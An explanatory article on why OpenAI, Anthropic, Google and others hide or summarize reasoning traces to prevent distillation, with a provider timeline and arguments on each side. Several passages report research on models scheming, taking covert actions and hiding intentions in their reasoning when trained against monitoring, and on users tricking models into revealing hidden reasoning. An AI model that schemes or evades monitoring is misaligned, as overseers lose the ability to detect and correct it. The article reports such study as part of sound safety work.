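# Hiding or summarizing the reasoning of AI models to prevent distillation

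## Reasoning traces, summaries and distillation

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, or the raw chain of thought, and the model generates it as it does the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the traces from users and showed a short summary instead. Most of the leading companies that sell access to closed models, which run only on their owners' servers, now do something similar. One reason is to prevent distillation, in which a rival collects a model's text and trains another model on it. The trace looks like the best text to collect. Whether hiding it prevents distillation, and what everyone else loses, depends on what a trace contains that an answer lacks.

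A model that answers immediately has to get everything right on the first pass. A reasoning model first restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons the paths that fail, according to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. This helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one, so it can build on its intermediate results. Traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on how hard the problem is, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

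### A problem worked through

A model asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both, might produce a trace like this.

> I need the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. But I have counted the multiples of 15 twice: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. There are 6 of them, so 53 − 6 = 47. Wait, taking away 6 once removes the double count, but those six numbers are still in the total once, and the question leaves them out. So I take away 6 again: 47 − 6 = 41. Let me check on a smaller range, 1 to 15. The numbers there are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, so there are 6. The formula gives 5 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 6, which matches. I can also count the full range another way: 33 − 6 = 27 numbers are divisible by 3 only, 20 − 6 = 14 are divisible by 5 only, and 27 + 14 = 41. So the answer is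 41.

The trace is about 300 tokens long, and the final answer, "There are 41 such numbers", is about seven. A different model usually writes the reasoning summary from the trace. Here the summary might read, "I counted the multiples of 3 and of 5 up to 100 and adjusted for the numbers that both divide. Because the question leaves those out entirely, I subtracted them twice, then confirmed the method on a smaller range." This summary is about 50 tokens long. It keeps the method but omits the arithmetic, the wrong answer of 47, and the step where the model rejected that answer.

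*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) used a sample of traces from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose traces are open to read. These traces averaged about 6,130 tokens. The paper also reports that summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had a median length of about 592 tokens and were typically a little under a quarter as long as the hidden trace.

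Length is a poor guide to how much a summary reveals, though. In a sample from Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary includes every division, so a reader could redo the calculation from it. Zhang and colleagues print a summary by GPT-5.4 mini for a problem about vectors. It lists the steps (compute one vector, compute the other, set up a proportion, solve) without carrying out any of them, and it garbles the first.

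Customers pay for the tokens in the trace, called reasoning tokens, at the same rate as the answer, whether or not they can read them. For the invented problem, the customer would pay for about 307 tokens and see seven of them, plus a summary at no extra charge. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a request for a joke used 148 output tokens, 128 of them for reasoning.

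Visible output is everything that reaches the customer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) counts final responses, reasoning summaries, and the model's interactions with tools such as a search engine or a code editor as visible output. When a model works on software for an hour, the tool interactions alone can make a long record, even if the reasoning trace stays hidden.

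### Teacher and student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, as Black Forest Labs did with its premium image generator.

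Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's owner forbids it, usually in the terms of use. The companies call this "adversarial distillation", and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses "distillation attacks" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, an authorized student can train on the teacher's internal activations or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible word. An outsider generally has only the text the teacher returns.

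The commonest way to use such text is supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained student practices reproducing example texts word by word. For each token in an example, the student computes a probability for that token, given the question and the example's earlier tokens. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average of minus log p over the whole text:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_N)]

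Here t₁ to t_N are the tokens of the example and p(tᵢ) is the probability the student gave to the i-th token. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. So training adjusts the student most on the teacher's tokens to which it gave low probability, and the student learns almost nothing from tokens it could already predict.

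Suppose first that the training example holds only the question and "There are 41 such numbers". The only token with any mathematical content is 41. If the student gives it a probability of 0.02, that token's loss is about 3.9, and training will push the probability up. But nothing in the text connects 41 with 33, 20 and 6, so the student can reduce the loss by memorizing 41 as the answer to this question, which doesn't help it solve the next one.

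Zhang and colleagues train their students on the trace followed by the answer. The final 41 is then easy to predict, since it follows "27 + 14 =" and even a weak student can add. The larger losses come earlier, in the trace. Many students would stop at 47, because subtracting the overlap once is the standard method for a slightly different question. The teacher's text continues with "Wait", and a student that gave that continuation a probability of 0.01 takes a loss of 4.6 at exactly the point where it would otherwise have gone wrong. The same applies to the check on a smaller range. Over thousands of problems the numbers change but these steps recur, so the student can carry them over to a new problem, where it writes its own trace first and computes its answer from that.

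Fine-tuning trains the student to imitate everything in the text, including dead ends, and Zhang and colleagues sometimes got better students from tidier synthetic traces than from the teacher's real ones. Also, few answers are as bare as this one. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, OpenAI wrote that it tries to teach the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer. An answer that read "33 + 20 − 2 × 6 = 41" would give the student the correct method in a dozen or so tokens, but not the false start or the check. OpenAI and others have tried to measure how much those missing parts are worth.

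In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. On the invented problem, traces that end in 41 would earn a reward and traces that end in 47 would not. Nobody has to write example traces. OpenAI says o1 learned through this method to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one fails. A teacher's traces therefore come from a long search that takes a lot of computation, and a student that copies them skips part of that search.

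The student's owner can also run reinforcement learning afterwards. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a realistic rival would do this, and that the copied text then doesn't need to be as good. In the example, a student that never reaches 41 never earns a reward, so it has nothing to improve on, but even a rough habit of checking will get it there now and then.

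### What a provider can send back

A company that sells access to a reasoning model has four choices about the trace. It can send the whole text, which is also what anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model gets. It can send a rewritten trace, close to the original in length and substance but reworded so that a person can follow it while a student model learns less from it. In the invented problem, a rewriter might keep all the sums and drop "Answer 47? Wait". It can send a summary. Or it can send nothing, so the customer sees only the answer and a count of reasoning tokens on the bill.

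Anthropic's developer interface offers the last two. No setting returns the raw trace, and the newest models return an empty field by default, so developers must request the summary. Another setting keeps the reasoning hidden and returns only progress updates, which are short notes between tool calls about what the model has found and will do next.

The model, however, has to get its own trace back in full. Suppose the model in the example reaches 47 − 6, then writes a short program to count the numbers directly and asks the user's software to run it. The model's output stops there. The software runs the program and returns the result in a new request, but a language model retains nothing between requests. Without the earlier trace, it would have the program and the result, 41, but no record of why it wrote the program or what result it expected. OpenAI found that returning the reasoning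 improved its 2025 models' results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

The provider can store the trace on its own servers between requests, an option OpenAI offers. Some customers cannot use it because their contracts or regulators require that the provider retain no data. Sending the trace to the customer's software in plain text would avoid this storage but reveal the reasoning, so the provider encrypts it. The customer receives an encrypted reasoning block, unreadable without the provider's key, and sends it back with the next request. For customers with zero-retention agreements, OpenAI decrypts the block in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing it to disk. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full trace with each block of reasoning, even when the readable field is empty, and checks that Claude produced it when the customer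 sends it back. Google's *Thought signatures* serve the same purpose for its Gemini models.

Encryption keeps customers from reading a reasoning block, but the model works from the decrypted text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that reasoning can contain private information that people miss when they review a conversation, because the reasoning is encrypted. On several recent Claude models, therefore, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it, so a leaked conversation does not expose the reasoning inside. The same rule makes it harder for distillers to move their collection to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

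### Who can read the trace

In this debate, "hidden" nearly always means hidden from users, who include rivals trying to distill the model. A distiller may be a paying customer or may operate several thousand fake accounts, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every technique it lists for collecting reasoning also has innocent uses. A provider that cannot reliably tell distillers from other users has to withhold the trace from both.

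A developer that hides a model's reasoning traces from the public can still have its staff or other models monitor them. In 2024, OpenAI hoped to one day monitor o1's traces for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It reasoned that this would work only if it did not train the traces to look presentable. Because this left the traces unpolished, it did not want to show them to the public.

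Outside researchers' access to reasoning traces depends on what they can negotiate. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, to test whether models pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a training method they tried together cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. The results relied on reading the models' reasoning, which ordinary o3 users could see only in summary. Researchers without such an agreement see only what other customers see, unless they use open-weight models, whose full traces are available to anyone.

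## What each provider shows, from 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, it wrote, under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought", that it had decided not to show users the raw chains of thought. The factors it had weighed included "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It explained the monitoring at some length but did not say what the competitive advantage was. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning work it had invested in.

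OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages. It published full traces from o1-preview, the early version it released that day, but only for a few showcase problems. In one, the model decodes a cipher that replaces each letter with two others, one before it in the alphabet and one the same distance after.

Customers saw less than these samples showed. In ChatGPT, a separate mechanism turned the trace into short readable steps, some of which kept the model's changes of mind. Willison quotes one from a crossword set by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, in which the model found that the first letters of 1 Across and 1 Down did not match and tried a different word. Developers who called o1-preview from their own software got only the answer, with no summary, but were still billed for the reasoning tokens. OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 tokens for reasoning on suitable prompts.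 It charged $60 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so a request that used the whole allowance would cost $1.50 for the reasoning alone.

OpenAI also warned people who asked about the trace. Some o1 users received an email telling them to "halt this activity" and threatening to end their access to the model, which the email called "GPT-4o with Reasoning", according to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*. One user reported that using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning inside ChatGPT after telling the model *not* to say anything about its reasoning trace, so the filter seems to have reacted to the phrase rather than the request. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking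 Strawberry About Its Reasoning* cites other reports that the word "reasoning" alone could trigger a warning ("Strawberry" was o1's code name).

### Early 2025: open traces

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with its full reasoning visible. The chat app displayed the reasoning as the model generated it, and the API returned it in a field separate from the answer. Anyone could download the weights, and the license let others train their own models on R1's output.

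Eleven days later OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, with the same kind of high-level summary as before. Within a week it began showing free and paid ChatGPT users what it called an "updated chain of thought", which was longer and more detailed but still not the raw trace. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes in full OpenAI's statement describing the procedure. The model first reasons freely, then goes over the raw text to remove unsafe content and simplify complex ideas. This second step also translates the result for users who do not write in English. Some users immediately complained that they had wanted the original.

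OpenAI gave two explanations for still hiding the original reasoning. It told the press that the raw text "remains hidden as it's hard to understand". Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, had been blunter in a discussion on Reddit. *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) quotes him as saying that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". Weil added that power users wanted the traces anyway and that OpenAI would look for the right balance.

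Weil's explanation accounts for more of what OpenAI did, because the company could have offered the raw text behind a button next to the tidy version if readability had been the only obstacle. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) nevertheless described the new display as a possible first step toward transparency. OpenAI introduced the display shortly after Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its research.

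Two more companies launched reasoning models that February. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let users of its Grok app read Grok 3's reasoning, but Musk said at the launch that the app obscured some of it to stop others from copying the model. The smaller Grok 3 mini returned its reasoning in readable form when xAI opened it to developers.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. The model returned its full thinking both in Claude's app and to developers, except for passages flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, which were encrypted. Anthropic called the visible thinking a research preview and left open whether later models would have it.

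### May to August 2025: summaries replace the traces

Until May 2025, Google showed the raw thoughts of its Gemini reasoning models in the Gemini app and in AI Studio, its site for trying out the models. It then replaced them with "thought summaries", which organize the material under headings and which Google presented as easier to understand and debug. The June 2025 version of Google's *Gemini thinking* recommends the summaries for checking the model's approach and for keeping users informed during long tasks. Developers had to turn the summaries on.

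Anthropic did the same that month. Its Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never sees that summary. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, from October 2025, gives the reason as "preventing misuse" but does not say which misuse. The first few lines of the output stayed more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic considered helpful to developers refining their prompts.

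When Anthropic launched Claude 4, it said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need summarizing, and that users would see the others in full. That figure is a share of traces, not tokens. The longest traces generally come from the hardest problems, where a student model has the most to learn, so a distiller lost much more than 5% of the useful text. Customers who needed the full thinking could ask Anthropic's sales team for it. For some months after the launch, customers could still get full thinking from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet without asking.

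xAI followed with Grok 4 in July 2025. Unlike Grok 3 mini, it returned no readable reasoning to developers, who could request only an encrypted copy.

OpenAI, by contrast, began showing developers slightly more in April 2025, when it let them request summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning like those ChatGPT users already had. Their organizations first had to verify themselves with OpenAI, as the company reminded developers in a thread on its forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. In the same thread, OpenAI confirmed that o3 and o3-pro sometimes omitted the summary, particularly when the request gave the model tools to use.

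In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight reasoning models, and here it left the reasoning readable. The models write their reasoning in a channel called "analysis" and their answer in one called "final". OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that software running the model should drop the old analysis text once the model has given a final answer, but must keep it if the model has stopped to use a tool.

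OpenAI intended the raw reasoning for the people who run gpt-oss, for analysis and safety research. They could choose to show it to their own users, but OpenAI advised against this because the text can contain harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions. OpenAI's hosted models do not show raw reasoning and, according to the guide, "will not offer this feature for the time being".

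OpenAI gives full access to the reasoning of gpt-oss, while its hosted models return summaries. This difference has confused some developers. One found a field for raw reasoning text in OpenAI's API specification and asked on the forum, in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, how to get output from it. The field works for gpt-oss.

### 2026: hidden by default

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped returning summaries of its models' reasoning by default, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary whenever a developer turns thinking on. On Opus 4.7, the field for thinking is empty unless the developer requests a summary, and the same now holds for fourteen Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Developers of other software had to adapt. For example, *llm-anthropic 0.25* (Willison, 2026), a release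 of a tool for using Claude from the command line, added support for Opus 4.7 and a setting for the summaries.

Anthropic says it leaves the field empty for speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't have to stream the summary. That is a plausible reason to omit the summary by default, but it doesn't explain why the full trace is unavailable. The documentation still cites misuse as the reason for withholding the trace.

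Other changes have narrowed what a developer can see:

- The more detailed opening lines are gone from Claude Mythos Preview, whose output is a summary from the first token. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models keep them.
- The progress updates between tool calls arrive as summaries too, normally a sentence or two long.
- A request that tries to get the reasoning written out in the answer may meet a refusal on the newest models, with the label "reasoning_extraction".

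Developers also cannot avoid the hidden reasoning by turning thinking off, because Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject the setting that disables it. Developers can only ask for less thinking. Anthropic's current table of thinking settings no longer lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full reasoning.

Anthropic presented its controls on returned thinking blocks as a protection against distillation. The controls cover accounts created from August 31, 2026 and, on its newest models, every account. In October, Anthropic called transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

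OpenAI's public language shifted in a similar way. It released its current flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026, and published its account of distillation three days later, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The account calls the trace "protected reasoning" and describes it as especially valuable training data because it can contain information that the answer leaves out. Willison's reading of the phrase "competitive advantage" two years earlier was similar. OpenAI now puts more weight on safety, above all the risk that a copied model will help with cyberattacks the original would refuse.

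What customers receive has changed less than the language. ChatGPT users still see summaries. OpenAI stated in its spring 2026 guide that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens to developers but will return a summary if they set a parameter to "auto", "concise" or "detailed". From late March 2026, the "concise" setting returned nothing on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. A forum member reproduced the fault and reported it to OpenAI in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

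Google's developer interface returns only the final output unless the developer turns on summaries, according to *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of its documentation, which uses a Gemini 3 model as its example. With summaries on, the response also contains separate "thought" steps, each with a readable summary. Google sends the full reasoning only in the encrypted signatures, which developers using Gemini 3 must send back even when they set the model to its lowest thinking level. A developer who keeps the default settings on the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google therefore gets an answer and no readable reasoning.

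Chinese developers have mostly followed DeepSeek in showing their models' reasoning. In 2025 Alibaba's cloud service returned readable reasoning even from Qwen models whose weights Alibaba had not released. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can read its reasoning, including companies that hide the reasoning of their own models. One such model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. A US government center rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, according to The Tribune, and Anthropic says that Zhipu built it partly with capabilities extracted from American models.

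### The providers compared

| Provider and models | What ordinary users see | What developers see | Who can get the full trace | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Answers, summaries and tool use | A summary on request, and encrypted reasoning | OpenAI, and outside evaluators by agreement | 2024: user experience, competitive advantage, monitoring. 2025: the raw text is hard to understand. 2026: copies would lack safeguards |
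| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | A summary or short progress updates, depending on the app | An empty field by default, a summary on request, and encrypted reasoning | Anthropic. In 2025, also some customers through its sales team | 2025: "preventing misuse". 2026: distillation |
| Google, Gemini 3 | A summary | The answer by default, a summary on request, and encrypted signatures | Google | Summaries are easier to understand and debug |
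| xAI, Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025) | Grok 3: the reasoning with parts obscured | Grok 3 mini: readable reasoning. Grok 4: encrypted reasoning only | Grok 3 mini: any developer. Grok 4: xAI | To stop others from copying the model |
| DeepSeek, R1 | The full trace | The full trace | Anyone | Nothing hidden, and the license allows training on the output |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Depends on the app | The full trace, if they run the model | Anyone who runs the model | Nothing to hide once the weights are public |
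| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Depends on the operator, whom OpenAI advises not to show it | The full trace | Anyone who runs the model | Readable for analysis and safety research |

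## The case for hiding the reasoning

Companies have mainly given three arguments for withholding reasoning traces. The competitive argument is that traces are expensive to produce and valuable to rivals, so a company that shows them gives away its investment. The safeguards argument is that a copied model can pick up dangerous skills without the limits placed on its teacher. The monitoring argument, which OpenAI made in 2024, is that developers can use traces to monitor a model only if they never train the traces to look acceptable, and that they don't want to show users traces without that training. Each argument could be right even if the other two were wrong, and they don't all justify hiding traces from the same people.

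### The competitive argument

The leading developers have no better model to learn from and have used up most of the text on the internet, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning. American firms now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A rival that could read the reasoning traces would get the benefit of that training and pay only for the tokens.

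OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all argue that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities faster and more cheaply, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The NSA, CISA and FBI agree, writing in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese distillers develop their models much faster and spend less on training them. Google said it replaced Gemini's thoughts with summaries for readability. But outsiders had already used Gemini to build prominent early research on reasoning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, so Google also had valuable reasoning to protect.

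The companies are willing to lose money to prevent distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a closed developer's strategy depends on having better models than its competitors, so helping one of them costs the developer more than the distiller pays in fees. Anthropic may be giving up about 5–7% of its revenue through its latest measures, according to Hindustan Times.

The argument works only if distillation gives rivals a real gain and the reasoning trace accounts for much of it. The evidence of a gain is reasonable. Researchers put Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. CNAS reasons that companies in a highly competitive market would not go to so much trouble without a benefit. But it concedes that nobody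 can measure the gain directly, because an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders cannot get.

These estimates cover everything a distiller collects, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the trace. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers. But in the campaigns that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes, one company, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million of some 16 million exchanges. MiniMax targeted coding and tool use, and customers can see much of that work without the trace.

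Even if both premises hold, the argument only justifies preventing bulk collection. A rival learns very little from a handful of traces, and OpenAI published several when it launched o1. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its most powerful model to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. A provider could therefore show traces to everyone and limit how many each customer gets, but distillers spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic traced the 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account, and a programmer who works with Claude every day could easily reach that number. A limit strict enough to stop the distillers would also cut off ordinary customers.

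Companies have a competitive reason to hide their traces. It is less clear why anyone else should want them to, unless cheap copying would discourage companies from funding the research at all. OpenAI did not object to all distillation. In October 2024, a month after it hid o1's traces, it encouraged developers to distill its leading models through its own API and gave them instructions, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*.

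### The safeguards argument

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they also put safeguards around the models. OpenAI uses classifiers to screen what goes into and comes out of its models, restricts its API and investigates suspicious accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. A student model cannot acquire these surrounding safeguards from the teacher's text, because they run on the provider's servers. It can learn to refuse only if the text contains refusals, and a distiller who asks for help with ordinary programming will collect few of those and can delete them.

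The skills, however, can transfer through harmless text. OpenAI points out that a student model trained on many of its models' answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also serve an attacker. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the person means to repair it or exploit it. Similarly, a model that assists with biology research could also help someone develop a pathogen. Refusing dangerous requests therefore doesn't prevent the transfer, because the distiller never has to make one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding skills while learning little or nothing from their source's safety training.

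The argument also depends on whether companies that distill a model add safeguards of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic predicted that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's protections. In October it made a narrower claim, that companies had so far released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards. Its example was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits, according to the US government center that assessed it. Anthropic considers the risk greater when a distiller publishes the weights, because the skills then spread beyond any one government's control.

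Hiding the trace reduces this danger only if the student learns less from the rest of the output alone than it would with the trace included. OpenAI accepts this point. According to OKdiario, its internal study compared students trained on exact traces with students trained on what customers can see, and concluded only that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills.

CNAS describes four ways to use an American model to train a student model. A distiller can collect the American model's reasoning, or have it write new training data, clean existing data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning obstructs only the first. The other three work with visible output, and a grader may only need to return a score. CNAS also concedes that people can still trick American models into revealing their hidden reasoning. Anthropic says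 its own measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but that they may not keep working.

The safeguards argument applies to anyone who would release a dangerous copy, even a hobbyist group with no competitors, but not to a rival with safeguards as good as the teacher's. It also seems to apply more to some topics than others, so a company with no other reason to hide traces might withhold those on programming, security and biology but show those on crosswords. However, the Frontier Model Forum counts general reasoning among the skills that distillers want, because a model that can plan and handle unfamiliar tasks could help with attacks in many settings. That is a reason to hide traces on every topic.

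As with the competitive argument, the danger comes from bulk collection. A security engineer who reads one trace to check a repair doesn't create a new model, so the argument supports hiding that trace from the engineer only because the provider can't be sure who is asking.

### The monitoring argument

OpenAI's 2024 argument for hiding the reasoning would hold even if no rival had ever distilled a model. It assumes that the trace is legible and that it faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. It also depends on how the model is trained, so OpenAI ruled out training policy compliance or user preferences into the trace. A model trained that way might learn to write acceptable traces while its intentions stayed the same.

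OpenAI stated the first premise as an assumption ("Assuming it is faithful and legible"). The claim about training is better supported. The following year, OpenAI used its own research to warn against forcibly correcting bad thoughts, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*.

The company must also actually leave the trace alone, and OpenAI's announcement was not entirely clear about whether it did. OpenAI said it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to get around the rules, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the older GPT-4o. Teaching a model to reason about rules surely affects what it writes in its trace. OpenAI presumably meant that it did not reward or penalize the trace itself, but the announcement did not explain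 the distinction.

The claim that an untrained trace should be hidden is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. A company could instead show the trace with a warning, filter out the worst passages or, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, let developers decide what the public sees.

A better defense of hiding the trace is that showing it would lead customers to complain about rude or alarming passages. The easiest way for the company to stop the complaints would be to train the model to write nicer traces, which would ruin them for monitoring. OpenAI did not spell this out, but it listed user preferences among the things it must keep out of the trace, which suggests that it saw the danger.

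On that reading, the argument supports hiding the trace from all ordinary users, even those who read little of it, because one alarming passage is enough to prompt a complaint. It doesn't support withholding a summary, or hiding traces from outside safety researchers, who want them untouched as much as OpenAI does.

OpenAI conceded that putting useful ideas in the answer would only partly make up for hiding the trace. Monitoring models' reasoning has since gone from a possibility to a working practice. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes it as one of several layers of defense, along with safety training, behavioral testing and automated code review.

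### From competitive advantage to national security

In 2024, OpenAI cited competitive advantage as a reason to hide the reasoning. By November 2026, that argument took up only a short phrase, "Beyond intellectual property concerns", ahead of the safety risks. Most of this change happened in 2026. On February 23, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and the Frontier Model Forum published its brief the same day. OpenAI described its defenses in a letter to Congress that month, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

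The government soon took up the issue. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly based in China. In May, while President Trump was visiting China, Anthropic released a policy paper on competition with the country (Sokhansanj 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their advisory in September.

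CNAS argues that distillation threatens American national security. American export controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power, but distillation helps them catch up because American servers generate the training data. Once one Chinese developer's models have acquired the skills, other Chinese developers can distill them from those models, and the Chinese state can use them. CNAS reports that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Anthropic adds that distillation makes export controls look ineffective because observers mistake copied progress for innovation.

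The companies often present this argument together with the safeguards argument, but the two rest on different premises. Even if a Chinese model refused every dangerous request from the public, the Chinese military could still use a version without the refusals. The concern is who controls the copy, so this argument is closer to the competitive one, with countries in place of companies. CNAS's definition reflects that concern by counting distillation as adversarial only when the resulting model is for a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction or direction. The Frontier Model Forum's account has no such condition, so it could also cover an American start-up that secretly trained on Claude's answers.

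OpenAI says it is concerned because the risks grow as models improve at work useful to both attackers and defenders, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Talking about national security also has a political advantage, because a government will do more about a foreign threat than about one company's lost sales. After OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the case, Trump officials threatened sanctions on Chinese companies, according to Semafor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that public concern was reasonable but the solution was ultimately technical.

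Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe it as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, while Hindustan Times reports that much of the progress is homegrown. Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before adopting new restrictions.

The companies' actions also don't show clearly which argument matters most to them, since every argument is a reason to hide the trace. OpenAI shares signs of distillation campaigns with other model providers, including direct competitors, which is consistent with both a concern about safety and a common interest in holding off cheaper Chinese rivals. But it still hides its traces from those competitors. Of the arguments about distillation, only the competitive one gives a reason to hide them from an American company with strong safeguards.

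## The case for showing the reasoning

People object to hidden reasoning for different reasons, and some disagree with one another. Developers want to read the reasoning of the models they pay for. Security researchers at Cornell Tech argue that hiding a reasoning trace doesn't stop rivals from copying the model. Defenders of open models think distillation is normal and useful, but at least one of them thinks companies are entitled to keep their traces private. Others would accept hiding the traces from the public if auditors and safety researchers could read them.

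### Developers who want to see the steps

Willison, who builds software on language models, objected on the day OpenAI released o1. He wrote that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me" in this work. If he ran a complex prompt, OpenAI would hide key details of how the model had handled it, which he called "a big step backwards". He was also frustrated at paying for reasoning tokens he couldn't see.

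The complaint about payment is the weaker one. People pay translators without expecting to see the drafts. Translators usually quote a price for the job, though, while providers charge by the length of reasoning that customers can't read, so customers have to trust the provider's count. A provider could solve that by charging a flat price per answer, without showing the reasoning.

The complaint about working blind would remain. Suppose the model in the counting problem had answered 47 instead of 41. Its trace would show that it subtracted the overlap only once, so the developer would know to spell out "but not both" in the prompt. From the answer alone, the developer couldn't tell this mistake from an arithmetic error.

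Developers have another reason to want the trace now that models carry out long jobs with little supervision. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the developer O'Shei (2026) argues that the first sign of an autonomous process going wrong often appears in the trace. If developers see less of it, they notice problems later, and may find out only after the model has done something destructive. O'Shei accepts that the trace is not always reliable.

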